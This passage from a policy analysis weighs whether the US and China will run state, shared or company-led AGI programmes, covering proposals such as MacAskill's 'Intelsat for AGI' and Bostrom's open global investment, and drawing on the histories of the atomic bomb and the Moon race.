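Beijing has long placed such travel limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. If the reports are accurate, it now treats some private AI researchers similarly. This is stronger evidence of central control than anything in AI Plus, though researchers who need permission to travel abroad may still be free to choose their own experiments.

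Party committees are the hardest lever to assess. The Party's constitution calls for an organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, including private companies. Large firms therefore have committees, but the rule is little evidence of whether those committees influence research. If a committee only passed on the leadership's priorities, its effect would be hard to detect, because a chief executive could learn the same priorities from the newspapers.

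### A hidden or emerging central programme

Together, these powers would let Beijing impose a central programme quickly, but it may not be doing so. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He believes they want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, medicine, science and public services, and that they care more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about having the most capable model. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise argues that long-term development comes first in Beijing's strategy. Both claims concern China's current priorities, which could change.

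Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China for semiconductors. American export controls pushed Beijing to try to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain at home, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to do it. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, though commercial use is probably years away. So the Chinese state can organise a crash programme when its leaders want one, and outsiders can sometimes find out about it. The lack of visible signs of an equivalent for AGI is therefore some evidence that none exists.

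A search of official Chinese documents for "AGI" could easily miss a central AGI programme, because Chinese laboratories do not always describe their work in the expected terms. Qian gives two examples of work that American developers would recognise as a step towards self-improving AI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. The examples are only a weak sign of central direction, however, because companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their programming.

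A hidden programme would most likely be military. According to Chan, China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and the State Council calls in AI Plus for greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". An American congressional commission reported this year that China is seeking Nvidia chips for military AI. But armed forces can use chips to run existing models, analyse satellite images or control drones, and none of this evidence describes a military laboratory training a frontier model.

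A secret laboratory would also need people whose absence others would notice. DeepSeek had only about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Because the teams are so small and rivals constantly try to hire from them, outsiders would probably find out if even fifty senior researchers disappeared. A small programme would be easier to hide, but it would struggle to match the companies.

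There is better evidence for an emerging programme. In October Beijing launched a state-owned company, National Data Group, to develop and operate national data resources and help industries and regions share them. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the ceremony and called the company's creation a strategic decision by the top leadership, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The company addresses an obstacle that Qian identifies: Chinese developers have little incentive to exchange data, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers. It has not disclosed its projects or who will get access. Obliging private developers to pool their data would resemble the first stage of the Chinese programme in *AI 2027*, whereas a company that mainly supplied factory records to manufacturers would be another part of AI Plus.

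For now, the evidence suggests that China combines managed competition in training with growing central control over the inputs to training. Beijing has tightened its control over researchers' movements, foreign ownership, data and the chip supply chain, but companies still appear to set their own research plans and raise much of their own money.

The chip programme suggests how this could change. Huawei, rather than a ministry, coordinates the network of Chinese foundries and equipment makers, with government support. If China's leaders came to believe that AGI was decisive, they might choose one or two developers for the same role and have provinces, state funds and National Data Group supply them. That would be a state-directed programme without a new agency, and US officials might struggle to tell when it had begun.

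## The view that states will share a project instead of building separate ones

On this view, rivalry will lead states to share an AGI project, probably with the United States at its centre. If AGI is going to decide the balance of power, a state that can't build it alone has good reason to join one that can. Almost everyone who has written in detail about such a project is proposing it rather than predicting it.

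### Why allies might join forces

Some American allies make things that an American AGI project would need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan. If the United States tried to build AGI without its allies, these allies could withhold such supplies and pool them in a project of their own. But Belfield doubts this threat is fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

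Cost is another reason to cooperate. In 2024 Belfield expected that by about 2030 the data centre for a frontier training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A few of the largest companies might be able to afford that, but a country the size of the Netherlands could not. European countries jointly funded the physics laboratory CERN because particle accelerators had similarly become too expensive for the smaller countries to build alone.

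A state outside the project may also try to sabotage it, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, whereas a member that did so would damage its own investment.

These are better reasons for allies to want a place in the project than for the United States to give them one. The United States can buy Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips without giving other countries a vote on training runs. It has also accepted allies' help without sharing control before. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but Belfield points out that they had no part in its decisions and that the Americans denied them the bomb after the war.

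### Three designs

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the most detailed design in a January 2026 note for Forethought, calling it "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which matter to chip production. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission for any other run above 10²⁷ calculations, a limit that could change. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related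 trade.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

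The requirement for six founders matters because the other founders' consent could become the only formal check on Washington. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be just over two-thirds of the voting equity. Yet the draft treaty attached to the note leaves this requirement out.

MacAskill also wants physical safeguards, since votes give little protection if the host country can seize the machines. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

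Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme. Allied governments would help pay for the computing clusters and get access to the finished models in return. But the clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners. An ally that objected could complain or leave. The partnership would begin with a pilot training run. If that went well, it would get first claim on the newest chips, which would draw in private developers without banning their own work. Belfield ranks this arrangement above both private and national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

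In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting investors all over the world, including foreign governments, buy shares in one or more existing AGI companies. The host country, probably the United States, could still block a release or halt the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. To make the promise credible, the company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad. It could also fit its American data centres with a switch that kept them running only while enough foreign governments sent a coded approval.

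| | Coalition of democracies | US-led partnership | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may join | The US, allied democracies and private partners | Any investor, including foreign governments |
| Ownership | US 52%, other founders 15%, everyone else 33% | Governments and companies share the cost of the clusters | Shareholders, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country |
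| Voting | By equity, with extra majorities for major decisions | None; the US decides after consulting allies | By shares, some with many more votes than others |
| Custody of the weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | Secure American clusters, perhaps with copies at licensed bodies in member states | The company, perhaps partly abroad |
| China | May join, but not as a founder | Excluded, but may receive safety information | May buy shares |

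Only the coalition of democracies is clearly a shared project. The US-led partnership is closer to a state-directed American programme with foreign backers, and open global investment is company-run development with foreign shareholders. Bostrom, who proposed open global investment, thinks the present industry roughly matches it, and he offers the model partly as a reason to resist nationalisation.

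Bostrom also argues that it would spread influence more widely than an American national project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96. But the comparison assumes that votes follow shares. In his illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each. If those shares made up 1% of the total and the rest carried one vote each, their holders would have 91% of the votes.

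China would have little reason to give up its own development under any of these designs. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, but he presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Belfield counts Taiwan as a partner and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. He would instead offer China redacted risk assessments and test results. Bostrom would welcome Chinese investors, but he concedes that shares would not at present persuade a rival to stop, since the United States could still refuse to export its best AI. He notes that the original Intelsat also had a competitor, the Intersputnik network, which the Soviet Union built with other socialist countries. An allied project might therefore replace a separate American project without ending China's.

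### One Western project or several

A shared project would combine most Western AGI development, and it isn't obvious that this would be wise. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs a single project against several.

A single project would end the race among Western developers, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also slow a race among separate companies. The West would lose the benefits of competition, which leads developers to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Combining the West's chips could lengthen its lead and leave time for a pause at a dangerous stage. But China might centralise in response or blockade Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the project.

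The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target, and Chinese spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker attackers from stealing the model weights than to stop China.

The risk of concentrated power is the deciding argument against a single project. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to a small group. The public would probably have less access to advanced AI, and the project would work more closely with the president. Its designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them.

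The paper's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is greater might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

Forethought also disputes that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

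The coalition of democracies partly addresses the worry about concentration of power, because allies with a veto could restrain Washington on the largest decisions. MacAskill still lists this worry among his main hesitations about his proposal.

### What middle powers are doing

A middle power that doesn't want to depend on Washington or Beijing could try to build AGI itself. The national programmes that Belfield listed in 2024 were far too small for that. They included Japan's £585 million Fugaku supercomputer, Britain's planned AI Research Resource, and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputing programme. Such programmes provide computing power, but a frontier developer also needs a large research team and a plan for what to train.

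The European Commission was reportedly considering the most ambitious idea, a CERN-inspired programme that would spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Belfield thought this could become the core of a joint project without the United States. But it would have spent at most €20 billion a year, much less than he expected a single frontier cluster to cost.

In 2026 many middle powers also joined networks led by one of the two rivals. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November. The signatories pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) say that Beijing formed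 AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

The supply-chain declaration is some evidence against a shared project. Four of the eight allies in MacAskill's founding group signed it, though the Netherlands did not. VOA describes commitments to protect technology, infrastructure and private investment, but nothing that would give the signatories a say in what American companies train. The United States can apparently get a good deal of help with supply chains without offering other countries a say in that training.

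### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have been talking about accidents and misuse. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An administration with that policy seems unlikely to accept foreign vetoes over American models.

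VOA reported that by mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the two governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would use the coming summit to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing tests would be real cooperation, but the developers would still work separately.

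Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported him adding that the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. The US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

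Neither government announced an offer to pool development at either meeting. One of them, or an ally, could have made one privately, but public American policy is moving away from pooling.

### What would have to change

An allied project would become likely only if Washington wanted something it couldn't buy. Training might become too expensive for even the largest companies, or foreign researchers might refuse to help the United States dominate their own countries. American leaders might also come to expect explosive self-improvement, though MacAskill doubts it. He suggests that a small group of democracies should agree on terms before they approach Washington, which would give them more bargaining power than they have separately. Congress would also have to restrict frontier training outside the project, and the companies would probably fight that.

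A project that included China would require far more. Bostrom thinks there is only a remote prospect that both countries would close their domestic projects and join a shared one. He thinks they might reconsider if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk to humanity's survival. Even then, they would face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

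## Whether rival states copy each other's institutions: the historical record

The five views disagree about what rivalry does to institutions. If competition makes rivals alike, an American AGI agency would soon lead to a Chinese one, or the reverse. If each state responds to a threat through the institutions it already has, the two could pursue the same technology through quite different organisations. Scholars have argued about this for decades, mostly with weapons in mind. Writers on AGI usually cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing.

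### Theories of imitation

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) makes the best-known argument that rivals become alike. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself, and a state that ignores its rivals' successes falls behind. Waltz concludes that competition produces "a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". One of his examples is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other main continental powers copied it. Waltz argues that Britain and the United States did not because they were outside the immediate competition.

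Waltz's claim is hard to refute because it describes a tendency, which can hold despite many exceptions. It is also more specific about armies and weapons than about the offices that develop weapons.

Organisations also copy one another for reasons other than survival. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article), DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. Organisations may face pressure from a government or others they depend on, imitate one another, or hire professionals with the same training. DiMaggio and Powell link imitation to unclear goals and poorly understood technology, since an organisation that doesn't know what works can copy one that seems to be doing well. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell had watched colourfully dressed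 students change into muted business clothes before job interviews, though the clothes did not make them better at the job.

AGI fits these conditions well, because nobody agrees on what would count as AGI or how to build it. But organisations can only imitate what they can see, and hostile governments hide a great deal from each other.

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Evangelista disputes the idea that rivals develop weapons in the same way. He compared American and Soviet decisions on nuclear weapons, using designers' memoirs and declassified intelligence. In the United States, researchers and military officers proposed new weapons and then won over their superiors, whereas Soviet leaders ordered new weapons in response to foreign ones. The article *How technology fuels the arms race* draws the same contrast and adds that Soviet secrecy and hierarchy discouraged invention but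 let leaders concentrate resources and mass-produce a response to an American weapon.

If Evangelista is right, two rivals can have similar weapons but very different institutions. Similar arsenals would then be poor evidence that either state had copied how the other organised research.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that whether a state copies an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the state's armed forces must reorganise to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) explains that reorganisation is hardest when it changes a force's view of its purpose or threatens the standing of its elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and saw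 carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. A state that can't afford to copy an innovation may look for an ally that has it.

### The American project and its missing rival

The American bomb project began with Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist who feared a German bomb. He drafted a warning that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt, and in October 1939 Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium. In 1941 a British scientific committee concluded in the Maud Report that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the Americans to expand their work. The US Army took charge in 1942 through a new branch of its Corps of Engineers, the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves.

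Groves was in command, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the plants and the bombs and decided what the contractors made, so the project was state-run in the sense used here, even though most of its workers had private employers. The Corps of Engineers usually built things through contractors. The Americans didn't copy this arrangement from Germany, which had no comparable project.

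German physicists also feared an American bomb. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that nobody in Germany became more concerned about it than Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the country's nuclear research. This fear did not lead to the large, determined programme that we would expect by Waltz's logic. The German army took over uranium research in 1939, but the work remained scattered among institutes in Berlin, Leipzig, Hamburg and elsewhere. Even the post office paid for nuclear research, in the physicist Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory.

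In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research back to civilian scientific bodies. The research groups went on competing for scarce uranium and heavy water, and none of them built a working reactor. Historians still argue about how hard Heisenberg tried, but the army's judgement about timing is enough to explain why Germany never had an equivalent of General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

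American officials did not learn that Germany had no serious atomic bomb programme until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence team found German research papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project was too far along for the discovery to stop it. A government can build a huge programme in response to a rival programme that doesn't exist. The United States could likewise create an AGI agency because it mistakenly believes China has a secret one.

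Horowitz's theory explains the difference between the two countries better than Waltz's. The United States had spare industrial capacity and was not being bombed. Britain's experience also fits Horowitz's theory. Its scientists had made the case for a bomb early, but the country could not spare the factories in wartime, so it joined the American project.

### The Soviet Special Committee

Soviet leaders knew about foreign bomb research long before they had a large programme of their own. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, almost certainly from the British spy John Cairncross, as well as information about German research. The intelligence made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research in 1942, while German armies were advancing into his country, and this led to a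 modest laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

American success had a much larger effect. At the Potsdam Conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin seemed uninterested but privately ordered his advisers to speed up Kurchatov's work, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee (1945), the wartime body through which Stalin ran the country, created a Special Committee to oversee all atomic work. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, chaired it. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists.

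The same order created the First Chief Directorate to supervise the laboratories and factories. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as munitions minister to lead it. The Special Committee would set the Directorate's budget, workforce and supplies, and state planners had to include these in the national plan under "special expenditures". The Directorate's institutes did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. No outside organisation or individual could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. The Special Committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the Directorate should take over. Beria was also to direct atomic espionage abroad.

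Much of this resembled the Manhattan Engineer District. Groves also had first call on scarce materials, kept his work secret from most of the government and ran intelligence operations against a foreign bomb project. Soviet officials had chances to study the American arrangement. They had spies in the project, and the US government had published an official account of it, the Smyth Report, about a week before Stalin's order.

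But the order mentions no American model, and Stalin didn't need one. He had spent four years running the war economy through the State Defense Committee, and the new body used the same kind of emergency power. There were also no private contractors to hire, so state institutes and factories did the work, and the secret police supplied prison labour for construction.

The evidence that the Soviet Union copied the bomb itself is much clearer. According to TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb*, Stalin and Kurchatov decided that the quickest option was to copy the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, had given the Soviets a description of it. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, showed Kurchatov parts of the spy reports on condition that he told nobody.

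German scientists and equipment also helped the Soviet nuclear programme. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025) describes files on six German specialists and a May 1945 order by Beria to move German equipment to a Soviet laboratory. The newspaper attributes the early success of the first test, in August 1949, largely to German experts and espionage. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book, emphasises the Soviet scientists who caught up with the Americans. These accounts are compatible, because even with a stolen design the Soviet Union had to build reactors and separation plants to produce plutonium. On either account, it took mostly knowledge and machinery from abroad.

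After the war, American and Soviet nuclear institutions became less alike. In 1947 the United States moved its nuclear programme from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, while the Soviet programme remained under Beria. American officials could hardly have copied his committee in detail. According to the Wilson Center, its papers were practically inaccessible to researchers for more than 40 years after it closed.

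### China's committee and its Soviet teacher

China's leaders decided to develop nuclear weapons in 1955, when the United States was their main enemy and the Soviet Union their ally. Soviet specialists helped design plants and train staff, and in 1957 Moscow promised a sample bomb. China put its nuclear industry under a government ministry, as the Soviet Union had, and followed Soviet practice in giving the ministry an uninformative name. It was called the Second Ministry of Machine Building, and its Soviet counterpart was the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Moscow went back on its promise of the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the following year.

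In 1962 China's nuclear ministry thought it could test a bomb within about two years, but it needed materials and help from other ministries. In November Mao Zedong approved the Central Special Committee, a group of 15 senior officials chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, to make the rest of the government cooperate. The existing ministry and its institutes still did the technical work, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. John Lewis and Xue Litai describe the committee's history in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988).

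Zhou's committee looked much like Beria's, as both placed a small group of leaders above a production organisation. Chinese officials may have learned about the Soviet arrangement from their advisers, but the Communist Party was used to setting up such groups and could also have arrived at the arrangement on its own.

In the bomb programme as a whole, China learned far more about organisation from its ally, the Soviet Union, than from the United States. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of shared professional training better than Waltz's account of competition, although rivalry with the United States was why China had a bomb programme at all. The committee itself was mainly a response to poor coordination at home. China could set up an AGI committee for a similar reason, for example because provinces were wasting chips that a leading developer needed, even if the United States did nothing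 new.

### The race to the Moon

In space, the United States reacted to a rival's success. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Chertok, a leading Soviet rocket engineer, writes in his memoirs, *Rockets and People*, that early Soviet successes spurred the United States to create NASA as a civilian space agency. NASA opened almost a year after Sputnik and took over an existing aeronautics research agency. In May 1961, weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy proposed landing an astronaut on the Moon.

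NASA chose the overall design for the Moon landing, and private companies built most of the rockets and spacecraft. The state directed the development, which was done largely in public.

The Soviet Union had no civilian space agency to copy. Its rockets came from state design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi 2014) shows that outsiders could easily misunderstand this arrangement. Soviet spokesmen presented Sputnik and Gagarin's flight as triumphs of Soviet science, but the Academy of Sciences, the institution most closely associated with that science, had hardly taken part in either. An American who wanted to copy the organisation behind Sputnik might therefore have copied the Academy instead of the design bureaus.

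The Soviet leadership committed to a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and even then it did not create a single programme. In 1965 two chief designers, Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomey, were struggling against each other, according to a history of the Soviet space programme published by NASA. Korolev asked the government to cancel Chelomey's rocket and concentrate on his own, the N-1. He promised a crewed orbit of the Moon in 1967 and a landing in 1968.

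A commission visited both bureaus that September. Korolev's engineers displayed at least ten metal models of their spacecraft, while Chelomey's deputies had only wooden ones. In October the leadership cancelled Chelomey's spacecraft but kept his rocket, which would carry one of Korolev's spacecraft around the Moon. Korolev's landing project continued separately, with a different rocket. The history compares this to NASA running two parallel lunar projects with different spacecraft. Part of the reason was that Soviet leaders wanted a flight around the Moon in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution in November 1967.

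Personal relationships also mattered. For the flight around the Moon, Korolev chose a heavier guidance system designed by an old ally, although his staff warned that it could delay the project by two or three years. He and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, nearly came to blows over the N-1's propellants and eventually stopped speaking. The N-1 went ahead without Glushko and failed in a series of explosions. Soviet censors kept the project out of the press until 1989, and in 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said the Russians had never been in the race.

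*The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*, by contrast, argues that the chief designers lost influence over policy after 1960 and that a handful of party leaders controlled human spaceflight for political purposes. Both accounts can be right. Party leaders could set goals, cancel a spacecraft and demand a flight in time for an anniversary, but this didn't make the designers work together. Even a ministry responsible for both bureaus failed to unite them, so a central body on an organisation chart is weak evidence of a unified programme.

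The Moon race does not fit Evangelista's pattern well, because the two countries seem to have swapped roles. The American president set the goal from above in response to a foreign achievement. In the Soviet Union, much of the pressure came from below, from designers who wanted to explore space as well as build missiles. According to Nikita Khrushchev's son, whom Siddiqi quotes, Korolev could telephone the Soviet leader directly after Korolev's bureau helped to test a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1956. Evangelista was writing about weapons, so the Moon race does not refute him, but it is a reason not to treat his pattern as a permanent feature of either country.

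### What the rivals copied

The table sets out the answers for each programme, with the Moon race split in two.

| Programme | Trigger | Who commanded | Who did the work | Secrecy | What it took from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Engineer District, 1942 | Fear of a German bomb | An army general | Companies and universities | High, but Soviet spies got in | British research |
| German uranium research, 1939–45 | Scientists' reports on nuclear fission | The army, then civilian research bodies | Scattered institutes | High | No organisational model |
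| Soviet Special Committee, 1945 | Hiroshima, after years of intelligence reports | Beria, under Stalin | State institutes and factories, with prison labour | Extreme | American bomb design; German experts and equipment |
| China's Central Special Committee, 1962 | Poor coordination late in the bomb programme | Zhou Enlai | A ministry and its institutes | High | Soviet training, plant designs and ministry structure |
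| NASA's Moon programme, 1961 | Soviet space successes | A civilian agency | Mostly companies | Low | The aim of leading in space |
| Soviet Moon programme, 1964 | The American Moon programme | Party leaders, with rival chief designers | State design bureaus | Extreme | The goal of a Moon landing |

States readily adopted their rivals' goals, and copied their designs when spies or captured experts made it possible. The clearest case of a state copying another's organisation is China's nuclear ministry, but China was copying an ally.

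The historical record partly supports the forecast of two state-run AGI programmes. If the United States pursued AGI through a national agency, China would probably take AGI more seriously, but it wouldn't necessarily set up the same kind of body. After Sputnik, for example, the United States created a kind of agency that the Soviet Union did not have.

Whether rival states appear to converge also depends on how broadly their institutions are classified. If the categories are state-run, state-directed and company-run, the American and Soviet bomb projects belong together, since both governments owned the plants and decided what to make. Someone who cares only about which government is in control could reasonably call this convergence, even though the United States relied on contractors such as DuPont and the Soviet Union used prison labour from Beria's camps.

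The American and Soviet governments could each have decided independently to run their own atomic bomb programmes, because a bomb needed enormous plants and had no private buyers. To show imitation, historians would need a more distinctive similarity, such as a Soviet office that made sense only in an American setting. The two programmes offer no obvious example.

The timing of these responses is evidence against one part of the case for two state-run programmes, which is that governments will act because they fear what a rival might build. Stalin had intelligence about foreign bomb research in 1942 and responded with a laboratory. He created the Special Committee only after the Americans had used the bomb. Washington reacted similarly to Sputnik. The Manhattan Project is the exception, because Roosevelt acted on fear alone, but the United States was already at war when the army took charge.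 In peacetime, China might therefore be more likely to create an AGI agency in response to an American AI system that visibly transformed warfare than in response to the announcement of an American agency.

Money was less of an obstacle than Horowitz's theory might suggest. The war had ruined much of the Soviet Union by 1945, yet Stalin told Kurchatov he could have anything he wanted. A dictator who thinks a weapon is essential can divert resources to it even if other people go without.

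### Why these are weak evidence for AI

The cases are few and not independent. The Soviet bomb programme was a response to the American one, and China learned from the Soviet Union. Manfred von Ardenne worked on both the German and the Soviet projects. The five cases are better understood as parts of one connected history, which began with the discovery of fission in 1938, than as separate experiments.

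The list also favours famous cases. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they were enormous government programmes that succeeded. German uranium research is included mainly because the Americans feared it. A fairer sample would include important technologies that rival states left largely to business. In his 2018 article, Horowitz suggests that competition over AI could resemble that in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, with capabilities spreading to many countries. Cases from those industries would probably make national agencies look much less likely.

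A project's fame may nevertheless influence what governments do. DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to copy successful models when they are unsure what to do, and those models can come from a country's own past. Advocates of an American AGI programme have invoked the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed, and Zhu Songchun of BIGAI invoked "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that included the bomb Zhou's committee oversaw. These were all recommendations, so they show only which precedents advocates think of. If officials think the same way, Washington and Beijing could each centralise AGI development by copying their own history, and the results might not look much alike.

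The atomic bomb differs from AI most in where the technology began. Fission came out of university science, but governments paid for almost all the work of turning it into a bomb. DuPont had no nuclear business to lose when Groves hired it. Private companies already build frontier AI, sell it to millions of customers and employ many of the people who understand it.

Computing is a closer precedent than the bomb. Evangelista notes that many Soviet observers saw a direct connection between the technological levels of the American civilian economy and armed forces. Soviet industry was good at mass-producing fairly simple designs but struggled with microelectronics and computers. To catch up, the Soviet Union would have had to imitate a whole economy, which is much harder than setting up a committee. China is in a better position because it already has competing private developers.

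Horowitz described two possible futures for military AI, and parts of both have come about. If commercial research drove progress, he thought, AI would spread quickly and the first country to use it would gain little lasting advantage. If computing became too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries, the leaders would pull further ahead. Since then, the cost of training has excluded most countries from the frontier, yet Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, even without a Chinese Manhattan Project. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems that each perform one kind of task, so his argument may not apply to AGI.

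*System on System Competition in Defense Innovation*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, describes the American and Chinese systems for developing military technology as putting growing pressure on each other. The historical cases suggest that such pressure can lead a government to spend more and demand faster results. They cannot show whether it would lead a government to take over a flourishing private industry, because none of the governments in these cases had one.

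## Whether a government could take over frontier AI: money, staff, security and law

A government that wanted to run frontier AI today would have to outspend, buy or command the companies that already develop it. In the United States the biggest obstacles are the researchers, who can resign, and the courts. Both are smaller obstacles for the Chinese government, but it can't get enough advanced chips.

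### What a national project would cost

Chessen and Martell's estimate of $100 billion a year for a modern Manhattan Project is now too low. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put the original project's peak cost at 0.4% of US output, equivalent to $122 billion. Output has since grown to about $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, and 0.4% of that is $130 billion.

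The latest investment plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta total $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project's peak year, and over 2% of US output. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

The comparison overstates the companies' spending on frontier AI, because their investment includes Amazon's warehouses, data centres abroad and servers that run ordinary business software. But if only a fifth of the money went on frontier AI, that would still be more than $130 billion.

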